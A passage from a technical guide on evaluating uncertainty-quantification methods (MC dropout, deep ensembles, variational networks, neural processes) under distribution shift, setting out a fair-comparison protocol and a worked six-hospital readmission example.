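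Each factor in the prior is largest when the predicted probability is one half. The factor for an input $x_*$ is about 25 times as large for network weights that give a probability of 0.5 there as for weights that give 0.99. At the training inputs, the labels outweigh this effect, but at an input unlike any of them, little else may constrain the prediction.

If the always-black pixel from the MNIST example is bright at test time, the only factor that involves its weight $w$ in a linear classifier is $\pi_*(1-\pi_*)$, which makes $\pi_*$ equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The prediction is then one half, a suitably cautious answer. However, the prediction is also one half if the pixel brightens by a barely visible amount, because nothing else limits the size of $w$. The exact prior can therefore overreact to small changes, although the approximation used in practice may hide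 this.

That approximation is a factorised Gaussian over the last layer's weights. A network computes the Gaussian's means and variances from the average features of the training inputs and the features of $x_*$, much as a neural process encodes a context set. The earlier layers are fixed in advance, so the method cannot respond to differences that those layers discard. Each test input also gets its own distribution over the weights, so there is no shared draw of the weights for predicting totals or averages across test inputs.

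Training this network requires examples of shifted inputs. Slavutsky and Blei create them by drawing many small samples from the training set, which differ by chance, and they penalise variation in performance between samples. They prove that, with enough samples, at least one will resemble the test distribution if that distribution stays within the range of the training data. The number of samples needed can be very large. In one of their experiments, 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images lack a certain attribute. The chance that at least 18 of 20 randomly drawn training images lack it is about one in six quadrillion. Samples with milder shifts may still help the network, but the theorem does not explain success on a shift this large.

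On artificial data, VIDS was the only one of four methods to get the pattern of uncertainty right. In one test, the training data left out the middle of the input range, and VIDS's error bars widened there. The theorem's main assumption does not hold in that region because the training data doesn't cover it. On real data, VIDS had the highest accuracy in all six classification tests, which used corrupted photographs and faces, and the lowest or nearly lowest error in three regression tests.

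The real-data results are for accuracy and squared error, so they do not establish better calibration. Each training set also contained 10% of the "shifted" kind of data, so the shift is more a change in proportions than a test on unfamiliar data. The three comparison methods all estimate uncertainty from distances to the training data, and the experiments include no MC dropout, standard variational network or deep ensemble.

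### Untested combinations

The table lists the tests among the studies covered here.

| Kind of shift | Variational network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | Neural process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs, same task | Graded tests, but not on ImageNet | Graded tests | Graded tests and natural shifts | Graded test only without a context set |
| New task, familiar family | Trained on each new task | Biomass, without labels from the new tile | Biomass, without labels from the new tile | Many tests |
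| New task, unfamiliar family | None | None | None | Swapped kernels, hares and lynxes |

None of these studies gives a neural process its context set and then corrupts the inputs step by step. Two tests come close. The corrupted-photograph test used with the Evidential Turing Process gave the neural process no context set. The biomass maps of disturbed forest covered only one level of change and did not include MC dropout. None of the studies includes a controlled test of a prior-fitted network, such as TabPFN, on tables that its generator could not have produced.

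The empty cells in the bottom row matter most for choosing a method. The single-task methods should do better when an unfamiliar task has enough labelled points, but with very few points a neural process might still do better despite its wrong prior. None of these experiments shows how many points the single-task methods need to outperform it.

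## Setting up a fair comparison

Any difference between two systems, such as in their training time, tuning or labels, can affect a comparison of their uncertainty methods. The protocol below removes these differences in the order a tester meets them. The order matters because some early mistakes, such as looking at the test data while tuning, cannot be fixed later.

### State the shift and the decision first

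Before choosing data or methods, the tester writes down what will differ between training and use, and what someone will do with the predictions. For example, the model might be used in new hospitals that take the same measurements, where a nurse will phone the 10% of patients at highest predicted risk. That description is specific enough to determine the test set and the main score, so nobody can choose them later to favour one method.

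A paper probably hasn't set up a fair comparison if it claims reliability under shift but measures calibration only on data similar to its training data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes calibration on such data as a weak predictor of behaviour under shift. Another warning sign is a main metric that changes from one table to the next.

The decision also affects which score is informative. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) ranks models by how useful they are for picking a fixed number of top cases and checks how well ordinary scores reproduce that ranking. On one bank dataset, Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.63 for the Brier score, 0.55 for NLL and 0.43 for ECE. The paper recommends reporting at least two decision-based measures alongside the usual ones.

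### Split the data and share the labels

The data need four separate parts, for fitting, tuning, recalibration and testing. Related records must stay in the same part, because otherwise a model can score well by recognising near-copies of its training data. Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, compared eleven methods for predicting how drugs behave in the body. They kept each group of similar molecules within one part, and repeated measurements of one compound in the same fold. If scores fall sharply when the data are split by group instead of at random, the random split was too easy.

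Every method should then receive the same labelled data, including at test time. If a neural process gets 50 labelled points from a new task as its context set, the other methods should get those points too, through retraining or brief further training. If the neural process learned from a thousand earlier tasks, the ensemble should also be able to train on the pooled data from those tasks. Otherwise the experiment measures the value of extra labels, as may be the case with the biomass maps. A reader can check for this problem by listing every label each method used before making a test prediction.

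### Use the same network and the same noise model

All methods should start from the same backbone, the part of the network that turns an input into features. A neural process also needs an encoder, so the models can't match exactly in size, but they can come close. A conditional neural process has one encoder and the latent version has two, so Lee and colleagues gave the conditional version a second encoder to equalise the number of parameters.

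A larger model does not always score higher. In Foong and colleagues' experiments on smooth curves, the convolutional neural process outscored the attentive neural process despite having far fewer parameters (88,486 against 530,178), so its lead cannot come from size. When the best-scoring model is also the largest, comparing it with a plain network that has the same number of parameters shows whether size explains the result.

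The noise model needs the same care. Lightning UQ Box's *Theory Guide*, a software library's manual, describes MC dropout and deep ensembles for regression both with and without a learned noise variance. If the ensemble learns this variance and the dropout model doesn't, the comparison is mostly between noise models. The usual sign of this mismatch is a method with ordinary accuracy whose errors are several times larger than its error bars throughout the data.

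For classification, the tester should also check whether the code averages probabilities or raw scores. The formulas in the *Theory Guide* average the raw scores of the passes and then convert the result to probabilities. In a two-class model, if one pass gives a class a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.5, averaging the probabilities gives 0.75, but averaging the raw scores gives 0.97. Averaging raw scores hides much of the disagreement between passes that the method is meant to measure.

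### Tune every method equally hard

| Method | Settings to search | Settings to fix and report |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, deep ensemble | Learning rate, weight decay, training length | Number of members |
| MC dropout | The same, and the dropout rate | Passes per prediction |
| Variational network | Learning rate, training length, prior variance, KL weight, initial variance | Weight draws per prediction |
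| Neural process | Learning rate, weight decay, training length, range of context sizes, size of the latent variable | Latent draws per prediction |

Giving each method the same number of tuning trials is a good start, but the search can be less thorough for methods with more hyperparameters. In a grid search, thirty trials can cover 30 values of a single dropout rate, but only about three values each of prior variance, KL weight and initial variance. If a plot of the best validation score against the number of trials shows one method still improving at the last trial when the others have levelled off, that method needs more trials.

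Tuning methods for a fair comparison can take a lot of computing. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) tunes 21 regression methods separately for each test condition. The tuning took about 3,150 hours of computing, more than the 2,850 hours for all 65,457 final models.

Fredsgaard and colleagues reduced the amount of tuning by giving every neural method the settings that worked best for the plain network. This isolates the effect of the uncertainty method from the effect of the network, but MC dropout then used a dropout rate that suited a network without dropout at test time, so it might do better with its own rate. They also found that tuning the neural network on one validation split selected the same configuration as tuning on all five in only about 18% of cases.

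None of the tuning should use the shifted test data. Trying 30 dropout rates on the corrupted images and reporting the best one tunes the model to a shift that is supposed to be unknown. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes a well-known case in which specialised methods lost most of their gains on artificially coloured digits once researchers stopped using the test environment to choose settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) therefore reports results separately for each method of choosing settings, and labels selection on test-domain data an "oracle".

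Tuning on a different shift from the one tested is legitimate. For example, one can tune on blurred images and test on cloudy ones, or tune on one hospital's data and test on another's. If a paper never identifies the data used to choose the settings, or uses different settings for each shifted test set, the settings were probably tuned on the test data.

### Include a plain network and a deep ensemble

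Comparing an uncertainty method with a plain network shows whether it helps at all, and with an ensemble, whether it helps more than using the extra computation to train more networks. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) quantifies the second comparison with the deep ensemble equivalent, the size of the ensemble that reaches the same log-likelihood as a given method after recalibration. On photographs like those used in training, many popular methods averaged dozens of predictions but only matched an ensemble of a few networks. Variational inference and dropout were among the weaker methods.

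Comparisons on tabular data need a third baseline, boosted decision trees. In Fredsgaard and colleagues' comparison, a ten-member ensemble of dropout networks had the best average rank, but the tree method LightGBM ranked first on the most datasets on two of the three main measures. It also came last on some datasets. If a paper compares its method only with MC dropout, an ensemble of five plain networks may give the same improvement.

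### Recalibrate everything in the same way

Training happens to leave some methods with a good temperature and others with a poor one. Ashukha and colleagues show that this can change how methods rank by log-likelihood, and recommend comparing log-likelihoods only at each method's best temperature. On ImageNet, randomly cropping the image for each ensemble member lowered the log-likelihood before temperature scaling but raised it afterwards. After recalibration, Bayesian networks also lost much of their advantage, and with three of the architectures, plain networks mostly matched the variational and dropout networks.

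Fitting the temperature requires data that the network did not train on. When a dataset has no spare validation set, Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half, fit the temperature on one half, score the other, swap the halves and repeat with five random splits. In a shift experiment, this is safe only for the familiar test set, since fitting the temperature on shifted labels would be tuning on the test data. The temperature fitted on the familiar data is then used unchanged on the shifted data. A comparison should report scores before and after recalibration together, because if the ranking of methods reverses, the original ranking mostly reflected differences in temperature.

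For regression, "the same recalibration" is harder to define. Fredsgaard and colleagues fitted one constant error bar for methods that don't produce their own, added a constant noise variance for dropout and ensembles, and multiplied the standard deviation by a factor for variational last layers. Scaling can widen or narrow error bars, but adding variance can only widen them, so this recalibration could not correct an ensemble whose error bars were already too wide. It would be fairer to replace every method's variance $\sigma^2(x)$ with $a\,\sigma^2(x) + b$ and fit nonnegative $a$ and $b$ on the recalibration data.

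### Too few draws make a latent model look worse

To score a latent neural process, the tester averages the probability of the targets over $L$ draws of $z$ and takes the logarithm. The average $\hat p$ is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which holds because the logarithm curves downwards:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log \hat p] \le \log \mathbb{E}[\hat p] = \log p.$$

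Suppose half of all draws give the observed target a probability of 0.8 and the other half give it 0.2. The true probability is 0.5, with a logarithm of −0.69. With two draws, both are good a quarter of the time, both are bad a quarter of the time, and otherwise there is one of each:

$$\tfrac14\log 0.8 + \tfrac14\log 0.2 + \tfrac12\log 0.5 = -0.80.$$

Suppose each draw from a model is equally likely to assign a target probability 0.8 or 0.2. Averaging the probabilities from two draws and then taking the log underestimates the log-likelihood by 0.11 on average. The error grows quickly when each draw covers many targets. With ten such targets, a good draw gives them a joint probability of $0.8^{10}$ and a bad one $0.2^{10}$. The true log-likelihood is −2.92, but the two-draw estimate averages −6.04. Using ten draws reduces the average error to 0.07.

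Among neural processes, the bias lowers the score only of models that use their latent variable. A conditional neural process has an exact likelihood, and so does a latent one whose decoder ignores $z$. Foong and colleagues saw this when they increased the number of draws. The estimate for a collapsed attentive neural process stayed the same, while the estimates for their other models rose. They used 2,048 draws to compare training settings. A deep ensemble has no such bias, because its members are the whole model. For MC dropout and variational networks, whether the bias matters depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. If the deployed system will average ten passes, the score with ten passes is the right one, but it understates what the method could do with more.

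The remedy is to increase $L$ until the score stops rising, and to show that curve. One can get there faster by drawing $z$ from the encoder after it has read the targets and correcting for this with weights:

$$\hat p = \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^L p(y_T \mid x_T, z_l)\,\frac{q(z_l \mid C)}{q(z_l \mid C, T)}, \qquad z_l \sim q(z \mid C, T).$$

The weights cancel the advantage of using the target outputs, so the estimate is still fair. Foong and colleagues found that the weighted estimate works only for models trained with the ELBO-style objective, because the direct objective never trains the encoder for this purpose. *Variational inference for Monte Carlo objectives* (2016) explains that without the weights, most sets of draws give far too low a likelihood and a few give far too high a one. A likelihood that changes sharply with the evaluation's random seed is therefore a sign of too few draws.

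### ELBOs, likelihoods and posteriors

An ELBO on the test targets equals the log-likelihood minus a gap of unknown size. For example, a latent model with a log-likelihood of −80 and a gap of 15 has an ELBO of −95. It looks worse than a conditional neural process with an exact log-likelihood of −90, although it predicts better. Comparing a variational network's ELBO with a test log-likelihood is a bigger mistake, because that ELBO bounds the log-probability of the training data and does not directly measure prediction on the test data. A table that reports ELBOs and log-likelihoods in one column, or under a single heading, cannot be used to rank the models.

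Test log-likelihood can rise even when a model's uncertainty about its parameters becomes less accurate. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) fitted a line to 100 points with a model that assumed too little noise. Under the exact posterior, the slope was between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. When they widened an accurate approximation to this posterior, the test log-likelihood rose because the extra uncertainty about the line compensated for the underestimated noise. The highest-scoring version gave a range of −0.29 to 1.99 for the slope, so it no longer ruled out a slope of zero. Getting the noise model right before comparing scores makes this error less likely.

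### Target points in the context set

Many neural process papers define the target set to include the context points, as Wang and colleagues do. That is a choice for training, but in a test it gives credit for repeating labels the model was given. The supplement by Lee and colleagues reports context points and new points separately. On curves like those in training, their bootstrapped attentive model had a log-likelihood of 1.38 at context points and 0.85 at new points. On periodic curves, the figures were 0.69 and −3.43. If half the scored points came from the context, the average on periodic curves would be −1.37, which would make a severe failure at new points look moderate.

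Leakage can also happen in less obvious ways. Two visits by the same patient may be split between the context and target sets. The code may scale a task's outputs by their mean and standard deviation over all points, which gives the model information about the target outputs. Lee and colleagues avoided this on their population data by computing both statistics from the context points alone. Some code also draws $z$ from the encoder that was given the targets but omits the weights that correct for this.

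Two checks catch most of these errors. The first compares record identifiers between the two sets. The second replaces the target labels with random values before the model makes its predictions. If the predictions change, the labels are leaking.

### Report differences, not just averages

One run on one split often fails to identify the best method. Fredsgaard and colleagues computed 250 scores per method and dataset, from ten ways of grouping the molecules, five folds and five random seeds. The method that led on a single fold with a single seed was also the overall leader in only 37% of cases on their accuracy measures, 20% on the Brier score and 39% on the interval score. With five scores per method, running one seed on all five folds reproduced the full ranking better than running five seeds on one fold. When compute is limited, more of the runs should therefore go to varying the split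 than to varying the seed.

The tester should run every method on the same splits and subtract scores within each split, as *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends. Suppose two methods' NLLs each have a standard deviation of 0.05 across splits, mostly because some splits are harder than others, and a correlation of 0.9. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.071 on separate splits but 0.022 on shared ones, so shared splits give the same precision with a tenth as many runs. The error bars around the two methods' averages can overlap even when one method does better on every split.

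Results for each OOD dataset should come before any average, since a single dataset, such as random noise, can determine how the methods rank. Tasks on which a method fails should also be reported separately. In their rainfall experiment, Foong and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of tasks where the Gaussian process had a very poor likelihood. They disclosed this, and it favoured the Gaussian process over their own method, but a table showing results both with and without those tasks would be more useful.

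The AUROC for detecting a model's own mistakes is a popular score, but it can't be used to compare models. Ashukha and colleagues point out that each model makes different mistakes, so the detection problem differs between models. Suppose network A makes five mistakes, and its uncertainty on them is no higher than average, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Network B makes the same five mistakes with the same uncertainty, plus five more on easy images where it is very unsure. B's AUROC is 0.75, although it is the worse classifier. Plotting accuracy against the share of rejected inputs avoids this problem.

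The last item is the amount of computation, listed separately for tuning, training and prediction, because an ensemble needs more training runs and MC dropout usually needs more passes per prediction. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* recommends matching computation where possible, because much of an ensemble's apparent advantage comes with several times as much training computation.

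### A plan for six hospitals

Suppose six hospitals, A to F, each supply records for 2,000 patients, with 30 measurements per patient and a label for whether the patient returned within 30 days. A nurse will phone the 10% of patients at highest risk. Hospitals E and F represent the places where the system will be used next. There, the inputs shift because the patients differ, and the task shifts because the same measurements may imply a different risk.

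**Data.** Each of hospitals A to D contributes 1,400 patients for fitting, 300 for recalibration and 300 for testing on familiar hospitals. In each of E and F, 200 randomly chosen patients form a pool of labels and the other 1,800 form the test set. Every method receives 0, 20 or 200 labelled patients from the new hospital, depending on which of the three conditions is being run.

**Methods.** The four main methods and a plain network share one backbone, and LightGBM is an extra baseline. The neural process trains on context sets of 0 to 200 patients from one hospital, with other patients from that hospital as targets. It then takes the new labels as context, while the other networks continue training on them. The variational network uses its fitted posterior as the prior for this step. The comparison should also include a plain network that uses the new labels only to add a constant to its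 log-odds. If 10% of patients return in the old hospitals and 20% in the new one, a constant of about 0.8 corrects most of the error, which temperature scaling cannot do.

Four hospitals are very few tasks for training a neural process, so a prior-fitted network such as TabPFN is a sensible second entry, provided its developers did not use this dataset. Its context would be all the fitting data and the new labels.

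To tune the methods, the tester treats each of hospitals A to D in turn as the new hospital and trains on the other three. The tester tries 30 random settings per method, which takes 120 fits over the four rotations, and keeps the setting with the lowest average NLL. Tuning uses no data from hospitals E and F. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* similarly nests its tuning inside each rotation. The tester then refits each method with five seeds, fits a temperature on the recalibration patients of A to D, and runs the test on E and F once.

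**Scores.** The main score is NLL in each new hospital. The secondary scores are the Brier score, calibration and the number of returning patients among the 180 whom the nurse would phone. If the difference in NLL between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.2 across patients, the standard error of the mean difference over 1,800 patients is about 0.005, so a gap below 0.01 in one hospital is weak evidence that either method is better.

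The main weakness is that E and F are only two hospitals, which adding more patients would not fix. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* advises holding out each centre in turn instead of relying on one fixed geographical split. The tester can repeat the whole plan, including the tuning, for all 15 pairs of hospitals and average the five results for each hospital. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still win in all six hospitals about 3% of the time by chance, and in at least five about 22% of the time. These figures are rough because the rotations share training data. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* adds that such a rotation does not guarantee success in kinds of hospital that the dataset lacks.

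| Result in the held-out hospitals | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The neural process has the lowest NLL with 20 labels, and shuffling those labels removes its lead | The neural process |
| The neural process leads by the same amount with 0 labels as with 200 | Its architecture or training, but not its use of context |
| The ensemble leads with 0 labels and keeps up with the neural process at 20 and 200 | The ensemble |
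| The variational network beats the ensemble by more than 0.01 after recalibration, in all six hospitals | The variational network |
| MC dropout stays within 0.01 of the ensemble everywhere | MC dropout, if one training run matters more than extra passes |
| The plain network with an added constant stays within 0.01 of the best method | The plain network |
| The order changes from hospital to hospital | No method |

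Plotting NLL against the number of labels shows where, if anywhere, the ensemble starts to outperform the neural process. Based on this plot, a hospital that can label 20 patients before launch may reasonably choose a different method than one that can label 2,000.
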